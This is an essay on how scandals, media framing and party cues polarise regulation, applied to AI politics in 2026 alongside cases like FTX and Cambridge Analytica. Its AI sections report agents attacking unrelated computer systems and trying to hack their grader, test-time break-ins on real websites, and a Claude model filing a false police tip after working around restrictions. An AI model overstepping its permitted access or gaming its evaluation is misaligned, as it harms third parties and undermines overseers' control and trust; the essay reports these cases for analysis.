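A control group read an ordinary business story about a retailer. Five other groups read about a real scandal at a large bank in their own country. Americans, for example, read about Wells Fargo's predatory treatment of its customers. One version gave only the facts. Each of the others added either comments from a left-wing party, comments from a right-wing party, an account of how banks had captured their regulators, or one victim's story. Participants then rated how far they agreed with six statements, one of which was that executives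 who take excessive risks should face jail. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more support for stricter regulation.

All five scandal articles raised support, by between 0.10 and 0.13 points, or 13 to 17 per cent of a standard deviation. If one reader in ten moved up a full point and nobody else moved, the average would rise by 0.10. The differences between the versions were too small to be significant. Contrary to Lee's expectation, the victim's story was not the most persuasive.

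A follow-up between August and October 2020, which used different banks and only the version about captured regulators, found a smaller effect of 0.06 points. Results for individual countries were inconsistent. Americans responded in the spring but not in the autumn, which Culpepper and colleagues attribute partly to the "fevered electoral climate" before the presidential election. The Swiss, who trust their banks more, showed no significant response either time.

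Comments from a party made no measurable difference, but this is limited evidence about the effect of party conflict. In every country except Switzerland, the left-wing and right-wing versions ended with nearly the same policy position, so participants never read about parties disagreeing about the scandal. The experiment shows that bank scandals increase support for regulation when the parties appear to agree. It also measured opinion right after a single article, whereas a real scandal can produce hundreds of articles over months.

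A series of bank scandals made financial regulation a prominent issue in Australia and led the government to appoint a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, in 2017. But when Culpepper and Lee surveyed Australians the following year for *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*, they found no significant relationship between the party people supported and their views on financial regulation.

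### FTX and a culprit with party ties

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had diverted customers' money. He was also the second-largest individual donor to the Democrats in that year's elections. Even so, about 70 per cent of each party's supporters thought a court should convict him.

Republicans and Democrats disagreed about the cause. In *Media effects revisited*, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler surveyed the same large panel of Americans before and after the collapse. By March 2023, 41 per cent of Republicans and 18 per cent of Democrats blamed the executives' moral failings, while 14 per cent of Republicans and 31 per cent of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation. Democrats who had heard of the scandal supported cryptocurrency regulation more than other Democrats did, by about 0.19 points on a five-point scale. Republicans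 who had heard of it supported regulation less than other Republicans did, by about 0.21 points.

This is partly because people had chosen their own news. In a separate experiment with 968 people, everyone who read about the scandal saw the same article, which covered both the fraud and the unclear rules. The article raised Republicans' support for regulation by 0.23 points and left Democrats' support unchanged, perhaps because it was already high. Republicans could evidently accept the argument for regulation when they came across it.

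Republicans in Congress continued to resist rules that they thought would hold back the industry. In June 2023 House Republicans advanced a bill that might have made it easier for cryptocurrency firms to operate legally, with little Democratic support, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Will Crypto Regulation Become a Partisan Issue?*

### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, told newspapers that the firm had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Facebook had known since 2015 and had not told the users. Facebook became the main target, and both parties had grievances against it. Otherwise the affair might have become an ordinary party quarrel, because Cambridge Analytica had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

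Culpepper, Lee and Shandler had people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States read news coverage of the affair. In all four countries, the coverage increased readers' support for regulating technology companies and made the issue more important to them. Readers' anger accounted for part of the change in their views.

When Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress in April 2018, Democrats concentrated on privacy and foreign interference in elections, while several Republicans asked whether the company suppressed conservative opinions. Many members of both parties said they wanted a national privacy law. Republicans generally wanted it to override state laws, which is called pre-emption, while Democrats wanted to keep stronger state laws and let individuals sue. Congress never passed such a law. In July 2019 the three Republicans on the Federal Trade Commission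 approved a $5 billion settlement with Facebook, and the two Democrats voted against it because they thought it too lenient.

California did pass a privacy law. A property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, was already collecting signatures to put a privacy measure on the ballot when the scandal broke. As Culpepper told Grossmann, legislators expected the measure to win and enacted a law themselves so that they could amend it later. When companies tried to weaken that law, Mactaggart went back to the voters in 2020 with a version that legislators could strengthen but not weaken, and about 56 per cent voted for it. Companies then promoted milder laws in other states, starting with a bill in Virginia that Amazon had written.

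### The leaked emails of climate scientists

In November 2009, someone copied more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England and posted them online, weeks before a United Nations climate summit. Critics said the emails showed climate experts manipulating data and keeping dissenting papers out of journals. Several inquiries later found no fabrication, though some criticised the scientists for a lack of openness.

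*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) reports that Americans' belief in climate change, concern about its risks and trust in scientists declined significantly between surveys in 2008 and 2010. An earlier working paper with the same title, based on a survey from December 2009 and January 2010, found that the Climategate leak had reduced trust mainly among conservatives and people with a strongly individualistic outlook. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

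Jon Krosnick, a Stanford researcher who had studied public opinion for 30 years, doubted that the emails had much effect. In Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that ClimateGate has had limited impact*, he called a sharp fall in regard for climate scientists "very unlikely". He thought cooler weather had persuaded some people that warming had stopped. The surveys cannot rule out this explanation. The recession and the fight in Congress over a bill to cap emissions also took place between 2008 and 2010, and either could have lowered concern. The uneven loss of trust is easier to connect with the leak, but people who already disliked climate policy were also the most likely to hear about the emails and believe the worst of them.

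A scandal on the other side of the climate debate had a similar effect. In 2015 *Inside Climate News* revealed that Exxon's scientists had predicted global warming accurately in the late 1970s, but the company later stressed the uncertainty in public. Culpepper told Grossmann that British, French and German participants who read about this wanted more climate regulation. In the United States, Democrats did too, but Republicans did not. By 2015 climate was one of the most partisan subjects in American politics, and both parties' supporters already had views about whom to believe.

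### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) also quotes him accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) reports that he considered AI safe to use at present but feared what more powerful systems might do.

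News reports describe his career differently. According to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Coxon left Anthropic after four months and gave up his shares. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits him with three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both can be right if he spent most of the three years at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) confirms that he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

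His role is less clear. ABC News calls him a former safety researcher at both companies, while The News International says he worked on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The second description is more specific and perhaps more reliable. The difference affects what his testimony can show, because someone who worked on pre-training would know what the people building the models believed but would not necessarily be an expert on whether the safeguards worked.

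Some of Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him in public, whereas companies in a scandal usually deny the charge or blame a few bad employees. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making models behave as intended, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, 2026). He also said Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause human extinction in the next few years.

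Coxon's warning was only partly a scandal by the definition above, because his charge was about what people in the industry believed and he did not accuse either company of breaking a particular law. In 2023, the heads of both companies had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. Readers were probably shocked by the gap between what the people building AI believed and what they kept doing. The post drew more than 100 million views within days, although Geoffrey Hinton had already left Google with a warning in 2023 and Jan Leike had left OpenAI with one in 2024. Coxon told ABC News that he had not expected a big response and that the timing must have been right. The test break-ins that summer may have contributed to the response.

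### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), urged companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

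He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026, he thought, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
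2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Here the company itself proposed outside control, which critics have to force on companies in most scandals. Coxon called the essay "a substantial step". The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a voluntary slowdown and that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the government. Amodei acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of seeking regulation out of self-interest.

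In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a federal law, including risk assessments, independent audits and limits on the speed of self-improvement. Amodei still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, which put him at odds with some of the politicians who had responded most strongly to Coxon.

### The first week in Congress

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post. According to Solender, most were Democrats and a handful were Republicans. The table shows some of the main responses.

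| Member | Party | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Bernie Sanders | Independent | Announced his bill with Rep. Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
| Rep. Ted Lieu | Democrat | Promoted his bill with Rep. Nathaniel Moran to require a human-operated "kill switch" |
| Sen. Ruben Gallego | Democrat | Proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI |
| Sen. Mark Kelly | Democrat | Said Washington "needs to wake up" |
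| Rep. Joe Morelle | Democrat | Wanted AI to be a top priority in the next Congress and criticised Republicans for doing nothing |
| Rep. Anna Paulina Luna | Republican | Asked for a special session on AI |
| Sen. Ted Cruz | Republican | Pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks" |
| Rep. Nathaniel Moran | Republican | Called for prudent policymaking and said AI needed to flourish |

The issue was not yet partisan. Lieu and Moran had already written a bill together, and The News International reported that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate had backed the same bill. Democrats also disagreed among themselves. One senior committee Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

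But the two parties' leaders were already moving apart. By 13 September, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had called on lawmakers to "act urgently", according to ABC News. Hallas (2026) reported in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, gave no sign of planning broad rules, and that President Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering.

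Blame was also shifting from companies to Republicans. Coxon had accused two companies and linked neither to a party. Morelle told Solender that Republicans "should be ashamed" of their inaction, and another House Democrat, Greg Landsman, said that even the industry wanted regulation but Johnson did not care. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, so Democrats could promise to act if they won and criticise Republicans in the meantime. A party that controls Congress can be blamed for not responding to a scandal, even if it had no part in causing it.

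### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed other unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). These actions happened during tests and internal use, and in most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

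The false tip did little harm because it was marked as spam. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (*Fortune*, October 2026) reports that the police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". Their objection turned what might have passed as a technical fault into a complaint about the company's candour. The complaint gave the political parties little to disagree about, because it came from a police department and nobody needed to change a law to agree with it.

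### Which disclosures would divide the parties

Suppose a leak shows that an AI company hid test results in which its model helped people design a pathogen. If the company had no strong party ties, both parties would probably condemn it, as they would after an accident, and disagree only about the remedy. One side could argue that existing fraud laws were enough.

The owner's politics could change this in different ways for each party. After FTX collapsed, Republicans could attack its founder, a Democratic donor, without asking for more regulation, while Democrats could ask for it without defending him. If a prominent Republican donor had hidden the test results, Democrats could both attack the owner and demand new rules. Republicans would then have two reasons to resist, so the parties would probably divide more sharply.

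Evidence of a secret favour between an AI company and an administration is the most likely of these disclosures to become partisan quickly. If officials had seen the bad test results and approved the model's release anyway, perhaps after a donation, the argument would soon be about the president, as it was over COVID-19. Even then, a split along party lines is not certain. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records. The programme had begun under a Republican president and continued under a Democratic one. In a House vote that July, 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats supported restricting it, but the proposal narrowly failed because both parties split. A favour that began under one president and continued under the next might split both parties in the same way.

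If a company's instructions for how its model should answer political questions leaked, Congress would probably respond as it did in the Facebook hearings. Republicans might complain of censorship and Democrats of misinformation, and their shared anger at the company would not lead them to support the same bill.

The people warning about AI could cause a scandal themselves, for example if somebody published private messages in which safety researchers admitted to exaggerating a danger. If Democrats and Republicans had trusted the researchers about equally before, both would probably trust them less afterwards. If one party's voters already saw AI safety as the other party's cause, the climate emails suggest that most of the loss of trust would be among those voters.

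## Changes in how the media present an issue

Most people learn of an accident or a scandal from the news, so their reaction depends partly on what journalists decide the story is about and whom they quote.

One reporter could present the test break-ins of summer 2026 as a configuration error, which would leave readers waiting for engineers to fix it. Another could present them as large companies trespassing on other people's property, which anyone can judge without knowing how an AI model works. A third could keep the technical account but quote a Democrat demanding a ban and a Republican calling the concern exaggerated. Readers of that story would learn their party's position but little more about the break-ins.

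The second reporter changed the frame, which is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others. The third supplied party cues. Either choice can turn a specialist subject into a public argument, but they divide the parties differently.

### Judging an issue by familiar values

In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict* (1997), Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One report framed the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free-speech version were more willing to tolerate the Klan's activities. Most people care about both values, and the reports seem to have changed which one the students thought mattered more in this case.

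Outside experiments, people often hear competing frames. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault gave some participants both sides of an argument, and these participants tended to choose the side that matched their existing values.

The way the media frame an issue can divide the parties before any politician has spoken about it. If coverage presents a technical question as one about the size of government, Republicans and Democrats can each answer it from their usual principles. A frame that appeals to something nearly everyone values, such as safe food, should attract attention without dividing them.

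### Genetically modified food in Britain

In 1996 the British supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling a purée made from genetically modified tomatoes. They labelled it clearly and charged less for it than for ordinary purée, and it sold well. Expert committees assessed the safety of such products, and few people took much interest.

Shoppers also had reasons to worry that year. In March, ministers admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to humans, after years of assuring the public that British beef was safe. In the autumn, American exporters began shipping genetically modified soya mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it. Journalists could now write about consumer choice, official reassurances and the power of Monsanto, the American developer of the soya. The *Daily Mail* called the products "Frankenstein food".

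The British argument over genetically modified (GM) food peaked in February 1999, when a group of scientists defended Árpád Pusztai, a researcher who had lost his post after saying on television that GM potatoes harmed rats. The Royal Society later judged his work flawed. *The Great GM Food Debate* (2000), a report by John Durant and Nicola Lindsey for Parliament's science office, describes how some newspapers went beyond reporting and campaigned against the technology. These included the conservative *Daily Mail* and the more liberal *Independent on Sunday*.

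Genetically modified food looked like a party issue in Britain for only a few months. The Labour prime minister, Tony Blair, defended it, and the Conservative leader, William Hague, called for a moratorium on commercial planting. Even then, the *Daily Mirror*, which normally supported Labour, drew Blair as Frankenstein's monster. An earlier Conservative government had also allowed the first modified products on sale. By the end of 1999, most large supermarkets had removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products, and the government had agreed with the industry to delay commercial planting during trials, which left the parties little to disagree about.

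The parties did not return to opposite sides later. A Conservative government passed a law in 2023 to ease the rules on gene-edited plants in England, and its Labour successor brought the new rules into force in 2025. Gene editing differs somewhat from genetic modification, but a lasting party divide over modified food would probably have affected it too. The most likely reason there was no lasting divide is that the frames appealed to both sides. Conservatives were familiar with worries about nature and tradition, and the left with worries about multinational companies.

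### Party cues in American climate news

The best evidence on party cues comes from American coverage of climate change. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) asked why Republican voters had become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of scepticism for 2001 to 2014 and an annual one for 1986 to 2014. They then used software to measure possible causes in news coverage from the same years, including cues from each party's politicians.

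Scepticism rose and fell with these cues, and the link was strongest for cues from Democrats, even among Republican voters. Merkley and Stecula call this pattern a backlash, in which people who distrust a party may take its support for a policy as a reason to oppose it. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank in California, also argues that Republicans heard about the dangers of climate change overwhelmingly from politicians they opposed, while even mainstream conservative outlets were less uniformly hostile to the science than is usually claimed.

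Two series that move together may have a common cause. Democrats probably talk about climate most when a bill is before Congress, which is also when industry groups and conservative commentators attack it hardest. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They consider the results further evidence that the cues affected opinion. But Mechanical Turk workers are not a random sample of voters, and one message in a survey is very different from 20 years of news.

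Republican doubts about climate change are harder to attribute to conservative values alone when compared with doubts about evolution. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that news consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' scepticism about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution, which presumably come from religion. Tesler also ran an experiment and compared periods and countries in which politicians sent different messages. In each case, public opinion on global warming varied with the messages.

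It matters for AI regulation whose cues have this effect. If voters mainly follow their own leaders, Republican voters will stay open to regulation as long as Republican leaders are quiet or divided about it. If voters mainly react against their opponents, Democrats' enthusiasm for regulation could turn Republican voters against it even if Republican leaders say nothing. The climate evidence supports the second possibility more than most accounts of party cues do, though Republican politicians were also speaking about climate in those years.

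### When strong arguments stop working

Party cues can also change how much attention people pay to the arguments. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested this in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013) with two survey experiments, one on offshore oil drilling and one on the DREAM Act, a proposal to give legal status to some immigrants who had come to the United States as children.

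Participants read arguments for and against each policy. An earlier group had rated some of these arguments strong and others weak. Some participants also read where the parties stood. In one version, Republicans and Democrats leaned opposite ways but were not far apart, and each party had members on both sides. In the other, the parties were far apart and most members of each party agreed with one another.

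People tended to side with the stronger argument when the parties seemed only mildly divided, even if their own party had taken the other side. When the division seemed stark, they followed their party regardless of how strong its argument was. They also felt more confident in the opinions they formed this way, although they had relied less on the arguments.

The description of the parties changed how people reacted in the experiments, and reporters have some control over that description. Suppose a newspaper covers a proposal to test AI models before release. If it quotes only the House Democratic leader in favour and President Trump against, Republican readers see their party as united against testing and may stop considering the case for it. If it also mentions that the Republican Nathaniel Moran co-wrote the kill-switch bill, they see that their party has members on both sides, which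 is closer to the truth, and they may be more willing to consider the case. The experiments measured reactions to a single text, so they cannot show how long either impression would last.

### Whether journalists lead or follow

A sceptic could reply that journalists only pass on divisions that politicians have already created. The political scientist Lance Bennett made the best-known version of this argument in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations* (1990). He proposed that reporters "index" their stories to roughly the range of opinion among leading officials. In *The New York Times*'s coverage of American aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, he found that critical voices became rarer when opposition in Congress weakened, although most of the public still opposed the aid.

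This objection is strong against the idea that journalists create party cues, because they cannot quote party leaders on opposite sides of a question until the leaders have taken sides. But editors still decide how prominent the politicians will be. In the first months of COVID-19, American newspapers soon mentioned politicians more than scientists, but network television did not, although it had the same politicians to quote.

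The objection is weaker when the media change how they frame an issue. In the British food dispute, newspapers campaigned against a prime minister with a huge majority, and Hague joined in after months of hostile coverage. The papers were often following campaigners such as Greenpeace, or Prince Charles, who had attacked the technology in a newspaper article in 1998.

Politicians also respond to the news, so they and the media seem to influence each other. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) analysed speeches about climate change from 1996 to 2015 in the Congressional Record, the official record of debates in Congress, and found that the agenda in Congress adapted to news stories and outside events, for better and for worse.

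### Five ways of presenting AI

American politicians already present AI in at least five ways, and some of these divide the parties much more than others.

The first frame is that people may lose control of AI. Sanders and Casar use it to argue for banning superintelligence. Some Republicans, including Moran, use it too, although Trump has dismissed such fears. Among voters, the concern is common in both parties. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) describes an October poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A computer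 scientist at the university noted that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others.

Trump prefers to talk about competition with China, arguing that a slowdown would give China an advantage. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, has used the same comparison to argue for light regulation. Democrats also worry about China but often want a different remedy. In 2025 Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, joined the Republican senator Jim Banks in proposing that chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced AI chips to China. Politicians in both parties therefore fear China, but it is mostly Republicans who conclude that America must not slow down. In the Associated Press poll, eight in ten adults gave human control a level of importance that slightly fewer than half gave to competing with China.

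A third way of presenting AI is as a story about Big Tech and the cost of living, especially the effect of data centres on electricity bills. In December 2025 Sanders called for a national halt to building data centres, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed letting local governments refuse them. Trump, who supports the industry, said in January 2026 that technology companies must "pay their own way" for power. In June he and Sanders both proposed that the public own stakes in AI companies.

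Voters in both parties oppose having a data centre nearby. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 65 per cent of Americans opposed one in their community and 11 per cent supported it. Republicans opposed it by 52 per cent to 18, and even Trump's strongest supporters opposed it by 42 per cent to 25. People mentioned electricity bills, the environment, land use and distrust of the industry. Framing AI around data centres and electricity bills could bring many people into AI politics, but cheaper electricity would not make AI models safer.

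Complaints about political bias in models are much more partisan. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* describes how Elon Musk and others on the right redefined "AI safety" in 2024. Developers had added filters to limit false or offensive answers, and one image generator went so far in avoiding racial bias that it could produce an all-Black portrait of America's founding fathers. Critics on the right called such models "woke". To Musk, safety meant removing restrictions he saw as censorship.

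Trump made the complaint official policy in July 2025, when he ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, urged companies to resist. If voters come to see safety testing as a way to control what models say about politics, Republicans may oppose it even when it concerns biological weapons. The two meanings can be separated, as Musk himself did when he supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026.

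The parties agree most easily when an issue is presented as harm to children. In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners) for minors. That year Congress also passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including those made with AI. Only two members of the House voted against it, and Trump signed it. But the framing can change once a law is in force. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 had broad support as a way to protect children, yet the right-wing party Reform UK now attacks it as censorship and wants to repeal it.

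The frames also differ in how much they motivate people to act. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act on them. Environmental damage scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Politicians who want votes or signatures therefore have some reason to emphasize local and familiar harms over extinction. Emphasizing one kind of harm need not reduce concern about the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States and found that reading about existential risk did not make participants less worried about immediate harms.

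### The September polls on risk and China

Politico commissioned a poll on AI in the week after Coxon's resignation. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gives further results by how people voted in 2024.

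| Opinion | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Development should pause | 48% | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| Development should continue because of its benefits | 31% | 28% | 40% | 12 points |

Most voters in both groups accepted that the risk was real, and equal shares considered human extinction "almost certain". They differed a little more about what to do. The margin of error was 2.2 points for the whole sample and larger for each group, so the difference between a 10-point gap and a 14-point gap could be due to sampling error.

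Slightly more of Trump's voters wanted a pause than wanted development to continue, although he had been emphasising AI as an economic priority and dismissing the danger. Those who wanted a pause had either not heard his position or not adopted it. Some may have given more weight to warnings from Musk and other industry leaders, since only 26 per cent of all respondents thought such warnings were marketing.

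Competition with China made the choice harder. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that, in the same poll, Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly likely to want to keep the lead. A voter can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still oppose a pause for fear that China would build it first. For politicians who want to stop regulation, competition with China is probably a better argument than denying the danger, because voters can accept it without giving up a fear that most of them already have.

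### Left-wing and right-wing news about AI

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, July 2025) compared the AI risks that different news outlets cover. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the harms in articles from January 2022 to October 2024 into seven categories. The American part covered 7,893 articles from 69 outlets and classified the outlets from left to right using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. The table shows the share of articles at each end of the scale that mentioned each type of risk.

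| Risk | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as cyberattacks and manipulation | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing and left-wing outlets could make opposite complaints within the same category. Under malicious use, right-wing outlets wrote about attempts to "make AI woke" and remove conservative opinions from the internet, while left-wing outlets feared that AI would spread far-right propaganda. Under discrimination, right-wing outlets wrote about bias against conservatives, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. Each side judged AI by values it already held, as one would expect from the framing experiments.

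Stories about safety failures had none of this political language. Right-wing outlets wrote about the possible extinction of humanity and loss of control over civilisation, while left-wing ones wrote more about weak safeguards in products such as ChatGPT. Before 2025, then, the fear that AI might escape human control was at least as common in right-wing news as in left-wing news. Democrats' prominence in the response to Coxon does not seem to have come from an older divide in the press.

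These comparisons are rough. Only about 460 of the articles came from clearly right-wing outlets, and Allaham and colleagues could not collect paywalled articles. Moderately right-wing outlets also covered economic and environmental harm more than any other group, at 40.2 per cent, so conservative news was far from uniform. Earlier research was also mixed. A British study from 2018 found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy, but an analysis of headlines in 2023 found no strong polarisation.

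Allaham and colleagues measured frames, not party cues, and the articles they studied end almost two years before Coxon's post. News reports in September 2026 did contain party cues, setting Democratic demands for action beside Trump's dismissals. The public had apparently not yet divided along party lines. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the subject.

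## Advocacy coalitions, donors and the choice of forum

Many arguments in the news come from people who were making them long before reporters took an interest. A lobbyist, a regulator or a university scientist may work on one subject for 20 years, while most legislators give it a few weeks. These specialists rarely work alone, and whether their subject becomes partisan depends a good deal on which party their allies belong to.

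### What holds a coalition together

The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s, mainly from American disputes over energy and the environment. An advocacy coalition consists of groups and individuals from different institutions, such as officials, researchers, journalists and lobbyists, who share policy beliefs and act together over years. In *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, Sabatier and Weible assume that specialists in a subject make most of the policy on it. By 1999 scholars unconnected with the founders had published 20 case studies on their own initiative, 15 of them by Europeans and Canadians, so the framework is less tied to American institutions than most research on parties.

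Some of a coalition's beliefs are much harder to change than others. Deep core beliefs concern matters such as human nature, or how to weigh liberty against safety. They are too general to settle the details of a policy. Cairney compares changing one to a religious conversion (quoted in *deep core beliefs*, a short online definition). Policy core beliefs apply these values to a particular subject. In AI policy, one example is the belief that government should be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Secondary beliefs concern the means, such as how soon a company must report an accident. Coalitions bargain over secondary beliefs all the time but seldom give up a policy core belief, because it is the reason their members work together.

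Coalitions also need resources, including the legal authority to make decisions, public support, information, money, skilled leaders and followers who will turn up to a hearing. A coalition that includes the regulator can win without much public support, while one with only volunteers and public sympathy has more reason to draw more people into the dispute, as Schattschneider expected losing sides to do.

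Opponents rarely persuade each other quickly. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe people in these disputes as pursuing goals but able to absorb only limited information, which they filter through their beliefs. Sabatier advised researchers who wanted to observe learning to follow a dispute for a decade or more. Large policy changes more often follow an outside shock, such as a recession or a change of government. Even if the shock changes no one's beliefs, it can give one coalition new supporters or a friendlier regulator, as the *Exxon Valdez* spill strengthened environmental groups that had wanted the same law for years.

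People in a coalition also tend to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. Sabatier and two colleagues named this the devil shift in 1987. It makes compromise look dangerous and leads both sides to raise more money to fight a threat they overestimate. Something like it may be happening over AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people to capture its regulators. A company that lobbies for rules on its own industry invites some suspicion, but the accusation leaves little room for the possibility that its staff believe their own warnings, as several of them said publicly in September 2026.

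The framework does not require a coalition to belong to a party. Two coalitions can oppose each other for decades while each has supporters among both Republicans and Democrats.

### Parties as alliances of groups

One common view is that politicians build parties to help themselves get re-elected. McCarty and Schickler (2018) associate this view with the political scientists Anthony Downs and John Aldrich. In *A Theory of Political Parties*, Bawn, Cohen and colleagues (2011) argue instead that interest groups and activists who care intensely about particular policies form parties to get reliable allies into office. In their theory, a party gives ordinary voters only as much as it must to win.

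They explain the idea with an invented country that has no parties. Its shepherds want a tariff on imported wool, its teachers want new schools, its coffee growers want a highway, and its clergy want to restrict alcohol. None of the groups is large, so they agree to support one presidential candidate, who says little about wool or highways and campaigns on the economy and national defence. He wins and bans the sale of alcohol on Sundays. The saloon keepers, who had ignored politics until then, look for allies and find that the teachers fear religious interference in their lessons and the coffee growers fear that other countries will respond to the wool tariff with their own tariffs. These three groups form a second party. After several elections, voters come to think that free trade, secular schools and public works naturally belong together, although the combination began as a bargain.

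The groups concentrate on nominations. Bawn and colleagues quote Schattschneider's 1942 line, "He who has the power to make nominations owns the party." The groups have two practical reasons for this focus. Office-holders always know more about what they are doing than the groups that support them, so it is easier to choose a candidate who shares the groups' goals than to supervise one who may not. A modest amount of money also has more effect in primaries, the elections in which American parties choose their candidates, because few people vote and those who do cannot use party labels to tell the candidates apart.

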